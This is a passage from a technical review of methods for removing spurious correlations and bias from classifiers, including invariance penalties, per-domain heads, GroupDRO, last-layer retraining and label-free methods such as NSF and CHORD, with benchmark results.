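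This qualifies Parikh and colleagues' conclusion that there is no reason to prefer marginal invariance. It also shows that fairness criteria that seem to conflict can follow from the same goal under different causal assumptions.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews with MMD penalties. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried a spurious signal about the rating. Since the rating causes the text, the theory predicts that a class-conditional penalty will work better than a marginal one. Changing the signal flipped 1.4% of predictions under the class-conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% under the best marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also badly reduced accuracy.

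The wrong penalty could do harm. When the task was to recognise clothing reviews without relying on their sentiment, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping adjectives such as "great" and "bad". For helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, only the marginal penalty improved accuracy when the correlation changed.

Neither kind of independence guarantees counterfactual invariance. Two groups can have the same distribution of predictions even if changing the attribute would alter the prediction for individual people. Where possible, one can instead intervene on the input. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes the same causal assumption as Makar and colleagues, for texts such as biographies labelled with an occupation. It uses a language model to change the names and pronouns that indicate gender and leaves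 the rest of the text unchanged.

### When invariance can still help

Removing an attribute can improve accuracy only if the data change between training and use. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove this for marginal invariance in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They assume that ordinary training produces features with all the information that helps to predict the label and nothing else. There is then something to remove only if the attribute's features help to predict the label in training, and removing it is harmless only if those features don't help at test time. These two conditions can't both hold when the training and test distributions are the same.

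Real backbones don't satisfy the assumption exactly, because pretraining can leave them with information the task doesn't need, as it probably did with gender in the 2018 pose network. But we have no reason to expect that removing such information will improve predictions on data like the training set.

Jones and colleagues tested the theory with 660 training runs on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, covering 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They compared ordinary training with Learning Not to Learn and repeated the analysis with a class-conditional method. When the training and test data came from the same unaltered dataset, Learning Not to Learn never clearly improved accuracy for either group.

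They then biased one group's training data by dropping examples, which changed the label frequencies, or by corrupting the labels or the images, and tested on unbiased data. Learning Not to Learn helped the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the attribute was easy to predict from them. It helped little when the label frequencies or the labels were biased, even though the test data did not have that bias. A gain in accuracy therefore requires the data to change between training and use, but such a change is not enough on its own.

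When the attribute was hard to predict from the images, removing information about it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features for the attribute and the task are more tightly entangled in such cases, so trying to remove one damages the other.

Parikh and colleagues consider marginal invariance useful when label frequencies are nearly equal, or when the target data have no labels to condition on. They also found that a weaker penalty balanced accuracy and parity better than full removal.

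It is hard to tell in advance whether a real dataset meets the conditions under which debiasing helps. A proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had the unbiased data could train on them instead.

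## Methods that leave the bias in the features, and biases without labels

Wang and colleagues used synthetic data to skew the training set while keeping the test set unbiased. They compared the confusion loss with methods that leave the bias attribute in the features and change only how the prediction uses it. The confusion loss lowered accuracy, while several of the other methods raised it.

### Ten classes in colour and greyscale

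CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with 5,000 training pictures of each. Wang and colleagues made a skewed version, CIFAR-10S, by converting 5% of the training pictures in five classes to greyscale and 95% in the other five, which left half of all the training pictures in colour. The test set contains each picture in both colour and greyscale, so a network that associates colour with certain classes makes more mistakes.

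A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S classified 89.0% of the colour test pictures correctly, while one trained only on greyscale pictures classified 93.0% correctly.

The table shows the average accuracy on CIFAR-10S and on a variant in which ImageNet pictures of the same classes replace the greyscale images. The last column shows the mean average precision for recognising attributes such as smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the bias attribute.

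| Method | CIFAR-10S | ImageNet variant | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.5 | 79.4 | 74.7 |
| Confusion loss | 83.8 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 84.1 | 73.1 | – |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| One head per domain | 92.0 | 83.5 | 76.3 |

For the confusion loss on CIFAR-10S, the paper gives 83.4% in its text and 83.8% in its table. With either figure, the drop of about five points is much larger than the variation between runs.

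The confusion loss also made the predictions more biased. For each class, Wang and colleagues counted the colour and greyscale pictures assigned to it. The test set had equal numbers of both, so the larger share should be 50%. It averaged 57.4% for the baseline, 60.1% with the confusion loss and 50.4% with one head per domain. Adversarial training did not remove the colour information either, since a linear classifier could still tell colour from greyscale with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0% before the training.

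### One head for each domain

The most accurate method on CIFAR-10S has two ten-class heads on a shared backbone, one for colour pictures and one for greyscale. During training, each picture updates the backbone and only the head for its own domain. The colour head is trained only on colour pictures, so the presence of colour can't help it tell the classes apart, but nothing discourages the backbone from encoding colour.

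Each head still learns skewed class frequencies. The colour head trains on 4,750 pictures of each mostly-colour class and 250 of each mostly-greyscale class. It should therefore output a probability of 0.19 for each mostly-colour class and 0.01 for each mostly-greyscale class when a picture reveals nothing about its class. The greyscale head has the opposite skew.

At test time, the network adds the two heads' scores for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Since the scores act like log probabilities, the heads' biases toward particular classes add up to log 0.19 + log 0.01 for every class and cancel out. This method doesn't require knowing which domain a test picture belongs to. Using only the matching head gave just 88.9% accuracy, because each head has few examples of half the classes.

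Wang and colleagues also trained a single head to distinguish all 20 combinations of class and domain. It reached 90.3% when they divided each output by the frequency of that combination in training, and 87.3% when they didn't. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 90.0%, so a larger output layer probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Oversampling is simpler, since it only repeats the rare combinations until they are as common as the others, but the network can overfit to the repeated pictures. Without random crops and flips, accuracy on CIFAR-10S was 79.2%. On the ImageNet variant, oversampling did worse than the baseline even with crops and flips, because the network overfitted to a few ImageNet pictures.

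Oversampling scored highest on CelebA, but the scores come from single runs, so the order of the top two methods is uncertain. The collection is large and less skewed. When an attribute is present, the more common gender accounts for 80% of the pictures on average. Using separate heads for women and men improved results on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every one with a skew above 80%. For less skewed attributes, training each head on fewer examples could hurt more than separating the heads helped.

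### Why removing colour did harm

Wang and colleagues suspected that learning to recognise objects naturally produces features that reveal whether a picture is in colour. To test this, they trained a network on colour pictures only, so there was no colour skew to learn from. A linear classifier could still use the network's features to tell colour pictures from greyscale ones with 82% accuracy. They argue that forcing a network to remove this information from its features would make it worse at recognising objects.

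However, an attribute can be predictable from features without being useful for the task. Rahbar found that even an untrained network's features can be used to predict which site a brain scan came from. The network trained on greyscale pictures also shows that colour isn't needed to reach 93.0%.

The correlation between colour and class seems a better explanation. On CIFAR-10S, the class alone predicts colour with 95% accuracy, so the confusion loss also penalises features that reveal only the class.

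That would also explain why Dinsdale and colleagues could remove sex from brain-age features with little loss of performance, since sex and age were roughly unrelated. It doesn't explain the ruler experiment on skin lesions, where rulers appeared only with malignant lesions. But the rulers had harmed the baseline so much that the network could improve even if removing their influence did some damage. A ruler is also a separate object, so its features may be easier to discard than those of colour or gender, which affect most of the picture.

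The two sets of results also come from different comparisons. The medical studies mostly compared the confusion loss with ordinary training or other adversarial methods. They found that it can beat a biased baseline, but did not establish that it beats separate heads or oversampling.

### Training for the worst group

Oversampling fixes the weight of each group in advance, whereas GroupDRO adjusts it during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group as one combination of label and bias attribute, such as blond men. The network minimises

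max over g of E[loss | group g]

so that only the group with the highest average loss counts. In practice, training multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × its loss) after each batch and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If η is 0.1, a group with a loss of 2 gains about 20% in weight relative to a group with a loss of 0.2. The features may go on revealing the bias attribute, as long as the prediction works for every group.

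Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA hair colour and on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA.

With standard settings, GroupDRO raised the worst-group score to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. A large network can fit nearly every training picture, including those in the rare groups. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the groups can correct little, even though the network fails on new pictures from that group.

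The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, GroupDRO scored 86.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 88.3% in CelebA. Ordinary training with early stopping scored 6.7% and 25.0%, because a network that can't fit all the data misclassifies the rare groups first. GroupDRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower.

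GroupDRO needs both the label and the bias attribute for every training image, so it can't use a separate dataset for each attribute as JLU can.

### Retraining only the last layer

A biased network may already have good features for the task and just give the shortcut too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but rose to 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

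Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes the backbone and fits a new linear head on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The new head gives the bird features more weight and the background features less. Fitting it takes minutes and needs bias labels only for the small set. Fitting the head on data held out from the first stage worked significantly better than reusing training data.

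DFR can't recover features the backbone never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The task was to classify the bottom half, but in one version the digit always matched the label in training. The networks then relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new head could still accurately classify bottom halves that showed clothing or other digits, but not those that showed cars and trucks, which were much harder to learn than the digit on top.

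Information the classifier needs may also be lost before the final layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### A robust head on a vulnerable backbone

With both methods, a new head can still learn the same shortcut from the backbone, as the hair-colour experiment in *BiasFlow* showed for GroupDRO. Deng and colleagues ran this test on backbones from six methods, and new heads trained on the skewed data had worst-group accuracies between 36.5% and 45.4%. When they trained new heads on balanced data instead, the backbones they evaluated reached about 79% to 84%.

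To protect the backbone itself, Deng and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between women's and men's average features within each class:

(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, women) − μ(c, men)‖² / d

Here C is the number of classes, d is the number of features and μ is a group's average feature vector. Aligning the groups' averages is a weaker condition than class-conditional invariance, because their full distributions can still differ.

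With the penalty and GroupDRO combined, the new head's worst-group accuracy rose from 40.7% to 64.1%, and the accuracy of predicting gender from the features fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. But the features also became less useful for predicting other attributes related to gender. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy makeup.

The protection mostly disappeared when the backbone was not frozen. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the skewed data, worst-group accuracy was 42.6% for GroupDRO alone and 44.4% with the penalty. The argument for debiasing the backbone is therefore strongest when other people will freeze it and train their own heads on skewed data. If they have balanced data, retraining the head may be enough.

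### Finding biases without labels

All these methods need somebody to name the bias and label it in at least some examples. Without such labels, one can look for examples that an ordinary network gets wrong. Just Train Twice (JTT), for instance, trains a network, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. This assumes that the mistakes come from the bias, but some of those examples may be mislabelled or just difficult.

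Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look instead at where examples lie in feature space. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), assumes that the shortcut is a stronger feature than the real signs of the class. Examples that contradict the bias should then lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own.

Suppose 95% of young faces are women's and 95% of old faces are men's. One feature is +2 for women and −2 for men, and another is +1 for young faces and −1 for old ones. The average young face is at (1.8, 1) and the average old face is at (−1.8, −1). A young man is at (−2, 1). His squared distance is 14.4 from the young average but 4.0 from the old one, so NSF would identify him as bias-conflicting without a gender label.

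If the gender feature were only +1 or −1, the squared distances would be 3.6 and 4.0, and NSF would miss him. In this model, NSF works when B²(2ρ − 1) > 1, where B is the strength of the shortcut relative to the real feature and ρ is the proportion of examples that follow the bias. B must be above 1.05 when ρ = 0.95, and above 2.24 when ρ = 0.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NSF may not work for weaker biases.

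After splitting each class in this way, NSF averages the two parts with equal weight. For the young faces, this gives (0, 1), so the gender feature cancels out. The method then learns a scaling factor for each feature to move all examples towards these corrected averages, which shrinks the gender feature. Finally, it keeps the original backbone unchanged and trains a new head on equal numbers of examples that follow and contradict the bias.

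A single feature space can give a noisy picture of the bias, so *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with CHORD, a method that uses several other pretrained networks. Each of these networks splits the classes by the same distance rule. CHORD tests each split by shrinking the difference between the two parts in the original network's features. It keeps an example only if the example was closer to the wrong class before this change and closer to the right class after it. When training the new head, CHORD tends to give more weight to examples supported by more of the networks.

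The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Li and colleagues compiled in the CHORD paper. MultiNLI is a contradiction task like the one Kumar and colleagues used, again with negation words as the bias attribute. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups based on the demographic identities they mention.

| Method | Bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
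|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |

NSF and CHORD do about as well as methods that use bias labels, except on CivilComments, where they do much better. The CivilComments result is surprising, and differences between the original studies may account for some of it. NSF and CHORD also fit their corrections on the validation sets. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that methods in this field usually rely on validation sets with many minority examples, which a new dataset may not have.

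Replacing the other networks' splits with random ones reduced CHORD's CelebA score from 89.1% to 75.3%, so those networks clearly contribute to its performance. But CHORD still uses only examples that look out of place in the original features, so it can miss a bias that is weak in those features. Like DFR, it also relies on the frozen features containing enough information for the task.

Methods without labels have the advantage of not being tied to a particular attribute. Li and colleagues tested CHORD on recordings of actors expressing six emotions, grouping the actors in five ways by sex, race and age. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.0% on average, although CHORD used none of these attributes in training.

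Another way to replace the missing labels is to assume that the cue that is easiest to learn is the bias. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use an image-generating model to divide each picture into separate concepts. They train a simple classifier on those concepts, select the pictures it classifies most confidently and treat the concepts that influence it most as the bias. They use these concepts to estimate bias labels for GroupDRO.

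This assumption can fail if the real signs of the class are easy to learn. The 2025 NSF paper makes this objection to methods that treat simple features as spurious, because a rule that identifies colour as the bias for reading coloured digits will fail when the task is to name their colours.

Zhao and colleagues' estimated labels were good enough to help. Without the method's additional grouping step, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.7% with the estimated labels, 89.8% with the true ones and 68.5% with random ones. But the estimates were right for only 50.3% of the training pictures in one of the four groups. The method also still uses some true bias labels, because Zhao and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep by its worst-group accuracy on validation data.

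### Several shortcuts at once

*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) deals with several known biases by first giving the network more information about them. The method trains a separate encoder to recognise each bias attribute. The task head receives the backbone's features plus a weighted sum of the encoders' features, with more weight on those most similar to the backbone's. This is meant to teach the head to discount the shortcuts.

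In a second stage, Dwivedi and colleagues drop the encoders' contribution to the prediction and fine-tune the network on the backbone's features alone. For each bias, they take the part of the encoder's features that is perpendicular to the backbone's and penalise the task loss's sensitivity to changes in that direction. This is only a penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the prediction ignores the bias.

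The method was tested on digits with two shortcuts, the colour of the digit and the colour of the background. When each shortcut matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, accuracy on unbiased test data was 25.5% for ordinary training, 69.5% for the best earlier method listed and 74.6% for this method. The method needs a label for every bias on every training example, and it has no encoder for a shortcut that nobody has identified.

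Removing a named shortcut could make a model rely more on an unnamed one. Zhiheng Li and colleagues called this the "Whac-a-Mole dilemma" in 2023, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses the effect using a simple linear model where the real feature and the shortcuts each add to the score.

Suppose a network classifies cars as city or country models. The car contributes 1 to the score for the correct class, the background contributes 1.5 and a nearby object contributes 1.3. When a cue points to the wrong class, its contribution is negative, and the network answers wrongly if the total is below zero.

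| Misleading cue | Both shortcuts active | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Background | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Object | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Both | −1.8 | −0.3 | 1 |

Removing the background makes the network fail on cars with a misleading object, because the background had been compensating for it. This happens even if the weight on the object stays the same. The worst group, where both cues are misleading, doesn't get worse because the network already failed on it.

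Some methods edit pictures to break a shortcut, for example by replacing the background. Alavi proves that with these methods, worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts, although accuracy for individual groups can fall. Deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real images. If the training data are free of noise, accepting even one invalid edit can make the model ignore the real feature altogether.

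The same attribute can also leak through other features. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, studied networks that first score an image for concepts such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", then use those scores to recognise an activity. When they removed the concepts most closely related to gender and retrained the classifier, it learned to leak gender through the remaining ones. So they instead removed the concepts at prediction time, by setting their scores to zero.

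Adversarial training worked better, reducing measured bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy. The adversary tried to predict gender from the model's output instead of its features, so the model could keep gender information that didn't affect its answers. Unlike a fixed list of forbidden concepts, an adversary that keeps training can also detect gender in a new combination of concepts.
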